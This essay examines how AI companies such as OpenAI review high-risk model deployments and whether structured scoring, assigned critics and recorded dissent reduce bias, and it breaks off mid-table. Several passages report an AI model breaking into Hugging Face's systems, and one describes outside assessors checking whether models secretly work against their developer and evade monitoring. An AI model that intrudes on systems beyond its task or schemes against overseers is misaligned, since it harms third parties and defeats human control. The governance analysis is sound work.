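# Whether bias-countering procedures improve high-stakes AI deployment review

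## What a deployment review decides and how it can go wrong

In a deployment review, an AI company decides whether people inside or outside the company may use a model it has built, and under what conditions. For most models this is an ordinary product decision. The stakes rise when a model might help someone make a biological weapon or break into critical computer systems, or might do serious damage on its own. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's safety rulebook, defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

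The review body, which may be a committee, a group of executives or part of the board, examines the evidence and then recommends or decides. In unstructured judgement, its members read the test results and discuss them without a fixed order, scores or roles. A company can add bias-countering procedures, which are fixed steps, roles or membership rules meant to reduce predictable errors. For example, it might ask reviewers to score each risk separately before anyone offers an overall opinion, or appoint someone to argue against release. Whether such procedures improve decisions depends on what counts as a better decision, which is not obvious.

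### The decision

A review body can approve a deployment, approve it with conditions, ask for more evidence, or hold it. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the company's leadership decides. Under OpenAI's framework, the group can declare itself confident in the safeguards and recommend deployment, request further tests of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose other conditions or stronger protections. The framework doesn't list outright rejection as an option, so a hold happens when the group finds the safeguards insufficient and nobody has a remedy ready. OpenAI also wants the group's recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still mitigating severe risks. This is sensible for a company that releases models often, but it probably leads a divided committee to settle on conditional approval. OpenAI said in August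 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) mentions conditions such as gradual release, restricted access, and hosted access, where the developer keeps the model on servers it controls. It also describes the decision as a loop in which the developer assesses the risk, adds protections and assesses again. If the risk is still unacceptable, the developer adds more protections, halts the deployment or recalls a model already in use. Approvals and holds are therefore both provisional, and a request for more evidence amounts to a hold for as long as the tests take.

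AI companies do sometimes hold back models. OpenAI halted the rollout of its GPT-6.1 Astra model in September 2026 after its own researchers voiced safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announes delay in training company's latest AI model*. In November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* reports that Anthropic postponed the launches because its safeguards were not yet strong enough to prevent misuse.

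Uses other than public release also need a decision. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, has separate sections on research, internal deployment and external deployment, with different protections at each stage. Keeping a model in-house keeps most outside misusers away from it, but the model itself can still cause harm. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios noted that the model responsible was unreleased.

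The internal decision has since become more pressing. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported in November that staff at both companies doubted whether some models could ever be released safely. According to unwire.hk's summary of that reporting, *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026), the companies were debating whether to reserve their strongest models for internal use or for narrow purposes such as scientific research. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that internal use does not guarantee safety either. Ziosi and colleagues point out that outsiders know far less about how companies make these internal decisions than about public releases.

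### False approvals and needless holds

A review body can approve a deployment that it should have stopped or changed (a false approval), or stop or delay one that was safe enough (a needless hold). A false approval may end in a public disaster, but it may also cause no harm, because a one-in-twenty chance of severe harm can make a deployment unsafe even though the harm usually won't happen. A needless hold costs money. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote of "costly delays", as Scripps News reported. But the hold leaves no proof that it was needless, because nobody sees what an unused model would have done.

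An outcome alone is thus weak evidence about the decision behind it, yet people rely on it heavily. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate the thinking behind a series of medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to +3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician chose a heart operation for a 55-year-old man. It would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. They knew the odds in both versions, so the death gave them no new information about the physician's reasoning. Across seven matched pairs of cases, they rated decisions 0.70 points higher on average when the outcome was good.

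Twenty students is a small sample, and each rated both versions. Many said they remembered their first answer and repeated it, which would have made the effect look smaller. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart-surgery cases with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. The gap between ratings after success and after failure was 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, a large effect. Even participants who said outcomes should not count showed a gap of 0.64, though with a wide margin of error (0.21 to 1.08).

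Outcomes provide some evidence about the quality of a decision. Baron and Hershey allow that a bad result is a reasonable ground for suspicion when the judge does not know what the decision maker knew, especially if the decision maker has a motive to hide it. Outsiders judging an AI company are often in that position. A series of results can also teach people the odds in similar cases, although successive AI models may differ too much for that to help much. It is fairer to judge reviewers by what they knew at the time and what they did with it, but this requires a written record. Ziosi and colleagues note that some regulators now require developers to give their reasons for going ahead.

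### Bias and noise

Reviewers approve or hold a model on the strength of an estimate of its risk, and estimates go wrong in two ways. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, compare them to the shots of teams at a shooting arcade. If a team's shots all land to one side of the bull's-eye, the team has a bias, and one could bet on where its next shot will fall. If the shots scatter widely, the team has noise. In judgement, bias is error that leans the same way across many judgements, and noise is unwanted scatter among judgements that ought to agree. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman gave the relation between them to Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*:

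mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose a deployment carries a 10% risk of a serious incident, and five reviewers, working separately, put the risk at 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10%. Their average is 6%, so the bias is −4 points and its square is 16. The estimates lie 4, 2, 0, 2 and 4 points from their average, and the mean square of those distances, 8, is the noise term. The reviewers' errors are 8, 6, 4, 2 and 0 points, and the mean of their squares is 24, or 16 plus 8. If the company averages the five estimates, it removes the noise but keeps the bias, and still puts the risk at 6%.

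Noise can be measured without knowing the right answer. In what Kahneman calls a noise audit, an organisation gives the same realistic case to several interchangeable employees and measures how much their judgments differ. Executives at an insurance company expected their underwriters to differ by about 10%, and the audit found about 55%. An AI company could run the same kind of audit by giving several reviewers the same file of test results. Bias is harder to establish, because somebody has to know the true risk. Noise can't be seen in a one-off decision by a single committee, which is what most deployment reviews are. Kahneman told Nesterak that whatever improves repeated decisions must improve unique ones too. That is plausible, but he presented it as obvious, not as a finding.

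Kahneman also uses "bias" for the mental habits that produce a lean. Five come up most often in worries about reviewers. Confirmation bias is the habit of seeking and crediting evidence that fits what one already believes. A reviewer who expects a model to be safe, for example, looks for flaws in an alarming test result but not in a reassuring one. Overconfidence is being more certain than one's record justifies, as when a reviewer is right only 70% of the time when "90% sure". Anchoring is the tendency to keep an estimate close to the first number one encounters, even a poor one. The sunk cost error is treating money and effort already spent as a reason to continue, although no decision can recover them. A reviewer might make this error about a model that took a year to train. Conformity is the tendency to move one's stated view towards that of the group or its senior member.

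In a company that wants to launch, most of these biases probably push towards approval, but some can push towards rejection. A reviewer who anchors on last month's incident, for instance, may overestimate the risks of a new deployment.

Conformity can also make a review body look more accurate while making it less so. Suppose that, of the five reviewers in the earlier example, the one who believes the risk is 2% is the most senior and speaks first. If the other four adopt that estimate, the noise disappears, but the bias doubles to −8 points and the mean squared error rises from 24 to 64. Agreement after a discussion is therefore poor evidence of accuracy unless the members recorded their views beforehand.

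### Caution and discrimination

The error equation treats an estimate that is 4 points too low the same as one that is 4 points too high. In deployment review, the two mistakes have very different consequences, and the reviewers must say yes or no, so it helps to count decisions as well. The following numbers are invented, but the arithmetic applies to any review.

Out of 1,000 proposed deployments, 50 are unsafe. Panel A stops 60% of the unsafe ones and 10% of the safe. Panel B, which has adopted a new procedure, stops 80% of the unsafe ones and 20% of the safe.

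| | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe deployments stopped, of 50 | 30 | 40 |
| False approvals | 20 | 10 |
| Needless holds, of 950 safe deployments | 95 | 190 |
| d-prime | 1.53 | 1.68 |

Panel B has halved the false approvals, but it also stops more deployments of every kind, including safe ones. A panel can catch more unsafe deployments simply by refusing more often, and one that refused every request would have no false approvals. The drop in false approvals is therefore not enough to show that the procedure is a success.

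Discrimination is the ability to tell unsafe deployments from safe ones, and its standard measure is d-prime. In the underlying model, each deployment gives the panel an impression of danger. Unsafe deployments give stronger impressions on average, but the two groups form overlapping bell curves. The panel stops any deployment above a cut-off, which a more cautious panel sets lower. A more discriminating panel has curves that are further apart, and d-prime is the distance between their peaks in standard deviations. To calculate it, we convert the percentages of unsafe and safe deployments stopped into positions on a standard bell curve, then subtract the second from the first. This gives 0.25 − (−1.28) = 1.53 for panel A and 0.84 − (−0.84) = 1.68 for panel B.

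That is a small gain. If panel A learned nothing and only became more cautious, until it too stopped 20% of the safe deployments, it would stop about 76% of the unsafe ones, or 38 of the 50. So eight of panel B's ten extra catches come from caution and only two from better judgement. The company could have had those eight by telling panel A to be stricter, without a new procedure. A panel that stopped 80% of the unsafe deployments and still only 10% of the safe ones would have a d-prime of 2.12, and it would catch more unsafe deployments than panel A without stopping more safe ones.

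Still, panel B's trade can be a good one. It prevents 10 false approvals but adds 95 needless holds, so it is worthwhile whenever a false approval costs more than 9.5 times as much as a needless hold. That is easy to imagine when the harms are severe. If each false approval carried a 1-in-100 chance of $100 billion in damage, its expected cost would be $1 billion, and panel B would be worth having as long as the average needless hold cost less than about $105 million. Two more weeks of testing might well cost less than that, but shelving a flagship model for half a year might not. Approving a model with conditions reduces the cost of caution, because a restricted release costs less than a full stop.

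The answer also depends on how common unsafe deployments are, which nobody knows for the most advanced models. If only 5 in 1,000 were unsafe, panel B would prevent one false approval for every 100 or so extra holds on safe deployments, so a false approval would have to be more than 100 times as harmful as an unnecessary hold for panel B to be the better choice. Even if 50 in 1,000 were unsafe, most of the deployments that either panel stopped would be safe (76% for panel A and 83% for panel B). Engineers whose launches were stopped would have some reason to complain, and a company that kept panel B would have to accept those complaints.

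The panels' track records would not reliably show which is better either. If each false approval had a 1-in-20 chance of ending in a visible disaster, panel A would still have about a 36% chance of making all 1,000 decisions without a visible disaster, and panel B about a 60% chance. AI companies make far fewer decisions than that, so proving an improvement from outcomes alone would take a very long time.

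### The competing views

People disagree about how to make a review body's judgement better, not just stricter. Advocates of structured scoring hold that reviewers judge better when they rate each part of the evidence separately, against fixed criteria, before forming an overall opinion. Those who favour organised disagreement think that groups suppress objections some members already have, so someone should be assigned to draw them out. Supporters of mixed membership argue that people from other fields, or from outside the company, bring facts and suspicions that insiders lack. Defenders of experienced judgement answer that every new model raises problems that no standard form covers, and that experienced people are most likely to notice them in free discussion. Others think authority and incentives matter most, because reviewers who cannot stop a launch, or who stand to lose by stopping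 it, will let it through however well they reason.

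## How AI companies approve risky deployments

OpenAI has published its review rules in enough detail for outsiders to follow a deployment from the first tests to the final decision. The rules specify a good deal about how the evidence is structured but very little about how the discussion is.

### A deployment at OpenAI

Suppose OpenAI has trained a model that is much better than its predecessors at finding weaknesses in software, and wants to sell access to it. Staff first check whether the Preparedness Framework of April 2025 applies. The framework covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release. It also covers any agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on its own) that substantially advances what such systems can do, even if only employees will use it, and any major change to an existing model, such as letting customers retrain it. In doubtful cases, the Safety Advisory Group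 decides whether the framework applies.

Next, staff test what the model can do in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each area has two danger levels, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model is rated High if it removes bottlenecks that limit attackers today, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is rated Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Models rated High need adequate safeguards before release, and those rated Critical also need them during development.

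Most of the tests are automated, and OpenAI decides in advance what score would suggest that a model has reached a danger level. The testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, because an attacker might get around the refusals. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's abilities, since users may later find better ways to draw them out.

Staff put the results into a Capabilities Report, which goes to the Safety Advisory Group. The group can decide whether the model has reached a danger level or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attempt by outside experts to misuse the model.

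Setting the scores beforehand makes it harder for a company to explain away an awkward result, but the group still makes what OpenAI calls a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence, including how reliable the tests are. Some discretion is sensible, since a badly designed test should not decide a launch. However, OpenAI scores the model but not the reviewers' own estimates of risk, so outsiders cannot tell how much the members disagreed before they talked.

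If the model is High, staff also write a Safeguards Report. The report lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the specific protections against each, how well those protections work, and how much risk remains. In our example, one entry might cover a criminal who tricks the model into planning an attack, and another might cover the model attacking a system nobody told it to touch. For each protection, staff are supposed to choose how to measure it and what level it must reach. They must also point out important gaps in their information.

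The group then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI attaches no number to that phrase, which is a likely source of noise because two careful reviewers could agree on every fact in both reports and still disagree about whether to release the model.

OpenAI may relax its safeguard requirements if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. The argument for this exception is reasonable, since withholding a capability that criminals can already buy elsewhere may protect nobody. But a company that wants to launch could easily accept that argument too quickly, so the duty to announce the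 change is valuable.

The group then sends its recommendation to OpenAI's leadership (the chief executive or someone the chief executive chooses), who can reject it or decide without the group. OpenAI says the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'", so it cannot stop a launch by withholding its advice.

The board's Safety and Security Committee is above leadership and can review decisions and demand reports. The framework gives the full board the power to reverse a decision or order a different course. It does not require the board or the committee to approve a launch beforehand, so a reversal might come after customers have the model. A late reversal matters less for a hosted model, which OpenAI can switch off, than for one whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) anyone can download and keep.

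### Who sits on the Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI describes the group as internal leaders from across the company who provide "a diversity of perspectives". The rules do not specify how many members it has, which professions they should come from, or whether any must work outside the teams that build the models, and they reserve no seat for an outsider. Leadership can therefore interpret diversity as it likes, and the public cannot check whether the group is diverse.

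Leadership appoints the members for one-year terms and may reappoint them. OpenAI says it does this to combine continuity with "fresh and timely perspectives". Short terms bring in people less attached to earlier decisions, but a member who wants another year needs the approval of the executives whose launch he or she may have to oppose.

Leadership also appoints the chair, a role that OpenAI expects to rotate, and the chair "makes any final decisions needed for the SAG". The framework mentions no vote, so if five members thought a model unsafe and the chair disagreed, the chair could still recommend release. OpenAI promises to document the group's decision and reasoning, and the group must give leadership its rationale, but no one has to record who disagreed or why. A divided group's recommendation might therefore look unanimous to the chief executive.

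Employees and outside specialists can also raise objections. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with limits for very sensitive information, and can report suspected breaches of the framework. The group may also ask outside specialists for an opinion. OpenAI did this when it launched gpt-oss, a model with downloadable weights, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. The company retrained the model to estimate how dangerous a malicious user could make it, and external assessors reviewed the method. Such a review can expose a weak experiment before the group relies on it. But the group chooses whether to ask for one, and is perhaps least likely to ask when it is already confident.

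### What changed in 2026

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would rewrite its Preparedness Framework because models were approaching or crossing danger levels it had first set out years before. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that much of the text dated from 2023 and that a new model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. The 2025 framework has no finished standard for models at that level and requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified one. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

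OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by early December 2026. The 2025 text therefore remains the fullest public account of who decides, although it may no longer match what the company does. When OpenAI published a separate framework for meeting its legal duties in May 2026, it still called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). The legal framework refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for the details of deployment decisions.

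In September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it should have structured safety documents before it continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. Ideally, each document would be a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star" and admitted that a safety case for AI may not be as rigorous as one for an aircraft or a nuclear plant.

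According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, on the financial news site Wallstreetcn, OpenAI's guidelines for AI training have a member of another team look for holes in the safety case and write a dissent with an independent assessment of the risk. The training team must reply. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. The board's safety committee must be able to see the case, and auditors should have enough access to verify it. The executives in charge of a run answer for its safety case in their performance reviews.

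The written dissent is the clearest bias-countering procedure in any of OpenAI's published rules. The company labels it "Dissents (pre-mortems)", according to the outline in thezvi's blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Psychologists use "premortem" to mean an exercise in which a whole group imagines that its plan has failed and writes down why. OpenAI's version gives the job to one person, so it is closer to devil's advocacy. It still ensures that the senior leaders see a written objection and the team's answer before they decide.

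The vetoes will make the process more cautious, but they will make it better at telling unsafe proposals from safe ones only if the three executives notice different problems. Suppose each executive judges as well as panel A in the earlier example, stopping 60% of unsafe proposals and 10% of safe ones. If their mistakes were independent, at least one of them would stop about 94% of the unsafe proposals and 27% of the safe ones, and d-prime would rise from 1.53 to about 2.13. If they always made the same mistakes, the two extra vetoes would change nothing. Three senior colleagues who read the same file probably share many of their mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller than if their mistakes were independent. The blog post's author, thezvi, would also give vetoes to the board and to technical staff, so that they are not all held at one level of management.

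The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not yet internal or external deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports, and in September OpenAI was still putting them into practice. A team at OpenAI may therefore have to answer a written dissent before it trains a model, but the public rules don't require this before the company releases the model.

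In November, OpenAI described a staged process in which a model must pass one safety review before internal deployment and another before external deployment. OpenAI says that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review a model in this process, which the board's committee oversees. Under the 2025 framework, by contrast, the group must assess every deployment the framework covers. The looser wording may exempt only minor models that never needed the group's review. If it also exempts dangerous models, it weakens the earlier rule. Only the rewritten framework can show which reading is correct. Either way, the separate review before internal deployment is an improvement, because it gives someone a reason to examine a model before employees start to depend on it.

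### Outside assessors at OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced that four outside organisations would work with its researchers as "embedded assessors". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the announcement also served to meet OpenAI's commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement in which the company accepted independent assessments of its safety controls.

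Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, has the most detailed public terms. Six of its staff will spend four months examining whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company, and whether the company would notice. They will test four claims: that training did not reward such behaviour, that models do not show it even in demanding tests, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that a model's reasoning would reveal it. For the first stage, Apollo receives unreleased models, training data and monitoring records, and can speak to selected researchers.

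METR, which measures what AI systems can do and how they misbehave, will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. It can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI concedes that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed. Transluce, a research lab, has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's tests for misbehaviour. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, will help monitor and debug training runs. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some of what it learns. In a post on the announcement, thezvi compares Goodfire's role to contract work.

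The assessors have much less freedom than employees. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of them can read the company's internal Slack messages. She thought only two of the four could really talk to staff. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, its assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This is a serious restriction because a worried engineer may be willing to speak only in private. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that this kind of work has no standards yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

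Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI can also approve the members of the research teams in many cases. Some vetting is hard to avoid when outsiders will handle valuable secrets, but it lets the company keep out its harshest critics.

The publication terms are better than the access terms. Apollo will publish two reports, which will identify any questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even when it supports one of Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask for cuts merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. It cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo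 can report the refusal, so readers would know that something was missing but not what it was. Transluce's terms are stricter because it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

Timing is also a problem. After the Hugging Face attack, METR and another research group had six days on site to investigate. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". A four-month assessment should allow more careful work, but it may finish after the launch it is relevant to.

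The announced assignments are to supply evidence, and none includes a vote or a veto over a release. Nor do they cover whether OpenAI follows its own rules, which bears directly on deployment review. Transluce may come closer to that question in early 2027, when it and OpenAI plan to carry out a second assessment of about eight weeks. Transluce would then receive information on how test results inform release decisions. That could give outsiders their first independent account of how OpenAI's reviewers use evidence.

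### Choices in designing a review body

In *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* (2023), Jonas Schuett, Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier break the design of a review body into five questions: what it is responsible for, what legal form it takes, who sits on it, how it makes decisions, and what resources it has. An ethics board in their sense might oversee model releases, advise the board of directors, check the company's risk management or receive reports from whistleblowers, and it need not discuss ethics in the abstract.

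A review body outside the company is harder for executives to pressure, but it depends on them for information. Making its decisions binding gives members more power, but also gives the company more reason to appoint people who will agree with it. Requiring a unanimous vote to approve a launch produces more holds than requiring a simple majority, even if members' opinions are the same under both rules.

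OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has wide responsibilities and can demand more tests. It is internal, leadership appoints its members, and its chair can make decisions on its behalf. Its advice is not binding, so all of its influence depends on leadership wanting to hear it. Companies can still defend this arrangement because an internal group can see confidential results quickly, and a chief executive who makes the final decision cannot later blame a committee.

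Other large developers also gave executives or internal bodies the final decision in the frameworks they published in 2025. Companies revise these documents often, so the details may have changed.

Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether to release a model. They drew on reports about the model's capabilities and safeguards, and on comments from staff and sometimes from outside experts. Before going ahead, they had to share the decision, the reports and the comments with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the board's members. The policy did not require either body to approve the release, but sharing the comments gave a critic inside the company a better chance of being heard by someone other than the two people in charge. Anthropic also promised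 embedded evaluators with employee-level access before OpenAI did.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 requires a safety case for a model that reaches one of its danger levels. The company may generally release the model only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the case adequate. The framework does not explain who performs that function or how they reach agreement, so this condition is difficult to evaluate.

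Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework of February 2025 gives the release decision to the executives responsible for AI governance, or to people they appoint. They receive the test results and a recommendation, which must argue, among other things, that the benefits of release outweigh the remaining risk. Internal audit and the board provide oversight. Under Meta's Frontier AI Framework of the same month, a leadership team reviewed the assessment of remaining risk and could ask for more information, require further protections or approve the release.

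The four frameworks differ most in what they require before the decision. Google DeepMind requires its reviewers' approval of a structured argument, while Anthropic's decision makers had to pass critics' comments to the board. The frameworks contain much less detail about the decision meeting. None of these companies promised to publish minutes or votes, so outsiders mostly see test results and a justification the company wrote after deciding.

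According to thezvi, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a joint standards body by early 2027, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It could make some review practices more uniform by setting common rules, although companies writing rules for themselves have little reason to make them hard to meet.

### What the law requires

The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, offers companies a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. A company that signs must define in advance how much risk it will accept, with a margin for error, and must not go ahead with a model that exceeds that limit. It must give the AI Office a written justification for its decision and assign responsibility for managing the risk, overseeing that work, and checking that it is adequate. The code also encourages a culture in which employees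 can challenge decisions.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company reviews risks and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model or to use one extensively in-house. New York's RAISE Act similarly relies on published frameworks and incident reports.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company interprets the European and Californian rules. It sets a much lower threshold for serious harm than the Preparedness Framework does, covering the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. It is also firmer about refusing deployment. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, OpenAI will not deploy the model until further protections reduce it. When the company accepts a risk, it must record its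 reasons and describe foreseeable conditions under which they would no longer hold.

That last requirement is a useful check on overconfidence. A reviewer who has to write "this holds unless users learn to remove the refusals" has named the evidence that should change the decision, and others can watch for it.

Neither the European code nor the Californian act prescribes how a review body should reach its conclusion. Companies do not have to collect separate risk estimates, appoint a critic, hold a secret vote or give an outsider a seat, so they can obey the law with very different standards of deliberation. OpenAI says only that it "may" ask external experts for advice. Lawmakers have some reason not to mandate a procedure, since companies could treat it as a formality and the evidence for it might be weak.

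An internal audit team could at least check whether a company follows its published process. In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023), Schuett proposes a team that would be independent of senior management, assess how well the company manages risk, and report to the board. The auditors could, for example, compare the Safety Advisory Group's working papers with the recommendation that reached the chief executive, and tell the board if the recommendation left out serious objections. Schuett acknowledges that such a team can slow a company down, and that senior managers may capture it.

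### Documented bias-countering steps

The table lists the review steps that the companies have documented. OpenAI has two rows because its training guidelines go further than its deployment rules. The other companies' entries come from their 2025 frameworks. "Not disclosed" means that the company described no such step there, although it may take one privately.

| | Independent scoring | Assigned critics | Outside members | Recorded dissent | Secret votes |
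|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, deployment | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | None; outside opinions optional | Not disclosed; the group's reasoning is on file | Not disclosed; the chair can decide |
| OpenAI, training | One critic assesses the risk independently | Yes, from another team | Not disclosed; auditors have access | Yes, with a reply from the training team | Not disclosed; each senior reviewer has a veto |
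| Anthropic | Not disclosed | Not disclosed; staff comment on reports | None among the decision makers; outside experts advise | Comments go to the board and the trust | Not disclosed |
| Google DeepMind | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Microsoft | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Meta | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

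## The case for structured scoring

None of the five companies describes independent scoring in its published deployment rules. The best-known argument for adding it comes from Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein. They advise decision makers to split a decision into parts, score each part separately on a common scale, and make an overall judgement only after scoring every part.

### Why delay the overall judgement

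*A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*, by Kahneman, Sibony and the business scholar Dan Lovallo in MIT Sloan Management Review, begins with the job interview. An interviewer who talks freely with a candidate forms an impression within minutes and changes it slowly. The impression is more coherent than the real person, and traits such as height or a deep voice influence it far more than they should. The authors think executives judge acquisitions and product launches in much the same way.

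A reviewer of an AI model could easily let an early result affect how they interpret later ones. If the first chapter of the file shows that the model refuses nearly all criminal requests, the reviewer starts to think of it as safe, and an ambiguous result in the chapter on monitoring then looks reassuring. Groups may be worse, because a team with a favourite option exaggerates its benefits and plays down its drawbacks.

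In the Israeli Army in 1956, interviewers' overall ratings of recruits poorly predicted the recruits' later performance. Kahneman had the interviewers score six traits separately, including punctuality and sense of duty. The simple average of the six scores predicted performance better than the old ratings had. The interviewers' intuitive judgments were also useful, as long as they made them after scoring the traits, and combining these judgments with the average gave the best predictions.

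Part of the gain is simple arithmetic. Suppose a reviewer's scores have a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points on a ten-point scale. If the reviewer scores *k* topics and the errors have a correlation of *r* with one another, the error in the average has a standard deviation of

2 × √((1 + (k − 1)r) / k)

If a reviewer's score on each of six topics is typically off by 2 points and the errors are unrelated, the average score is typically off by about 0.8 points. If a general impression influences every score, so that the errors correlate at 0.5, the figure is about 1.5. If the errors correlate perfectly, averaging six scores is no more accurate than using one. Splitting a decision into parts therefore helps much more when the reviewer judges the parts separately.

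### The Mediating Assessments Protocol

The Mediating Assessments Protocol turns this advice into a procedure. In a mediating assessment, people rate one aspect of the decision before making an overall judgement. For a board considering whether to buy another company, the procedure works as follows.

1. The decision makers choose a handful of assessments in advance, such as the quality of the other company's managers. They mark any that could sink the deal on their own and take those first.
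2. Staff investigate each topic and end each chapter of their report with a rating. The rating covers only how strongly the evidence in that chapter counts for or against the deal. Staff ignore the other chapters, and also ignore how important the topic is.
3. The board goes through the chapters in order. Members decide individually whether they accept the staff's rating, then discuss it and settle on a rating together. They hold back any comment on the deal as a whole.
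4. Once every rating is on display, the board discusses the whole deal and votes.

The board can stop early if it finds something disqualifying, such as accounting fraud. In *The Mediating Assessments Protocol*, an extract from their book on noise, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein add that each assessment should use an outside view where possible, starting from the record of similar cases and then adjusting for the details of the present one.

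In an interview reported by NZ Herald, Kahneman described the procedure's purpose as "basically to delay intuition". It doesn't turn the ratings into a decision. He and his co-authors advise against combining the ratings with fixed weights because executives dislike them and because the importance of one rating can depend on another. For example, a model that would be very useful to criminals is less worrying if almost none of them can access it.

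One recommendation for decisions that come up often is to compare each case with earlier ones. A venture capital firm that adopted the method keeps a list of the founders it has met. Its partners now ask whether a new founder belongs with the very best on the list or in the second quarter, instead of whether she is an A or a B. They also give a number, because one partner may use "strong" as high praise and another as a polite way to express doubt. Nobody may summarize the case for investing until the partners have reviewed all the ratings.

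### A model release on a score sheet

Suppose an AI company has built an agent that finds and repairs weaknesses in software, and wants to sell it to businesses. Five reviewers have agreed to make six assessments, the first two of which are make-or-break. A score of 0 means the evidence counts strongly against release, 5 means it counts neither way, and 10 means it counts strongly in favour. All details and numbers are invented.

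Staff first assess whether the agent stays within its assigned task. Based on their own tests, they estimate a 5% chance that it will break into another system within three months of launch. A reviewer asks how often comparable agents have done this, and the answer is 3 out of 12, or 25%. Staff then start again from 25% and lower it to 15% because this agent has better monitoring than most of the 12.

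Kahneman illustrated the outside view with the story of a textbook he was writing with colleagues. They expected to finish in about two years. One of them recalled that about 40% of similar teams had never finished and that the others had taken seven to ten years. Their book took eight years. The colleague had known about the other teams but had not thought of them when he made his own estimate.

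An AI company will find it harder to decide which cases are similar. If staff count all 60 models the company has released, 3 broke out, and the rate is 5%, the same as their original estimate. If they count only the four newest agents, two broke out, and the rate is 50%. A team that wants to launch can choose the group that gives the answer it wants, so the reviewers should settle the comparison group before anyone looks up the numbers.

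After reading the chapters, the five reviewers score each topic alone. They then discuss the topics one at a time and score them again.

| Assessment | Staff rating | Reviewers' first scores | Median after discussion |
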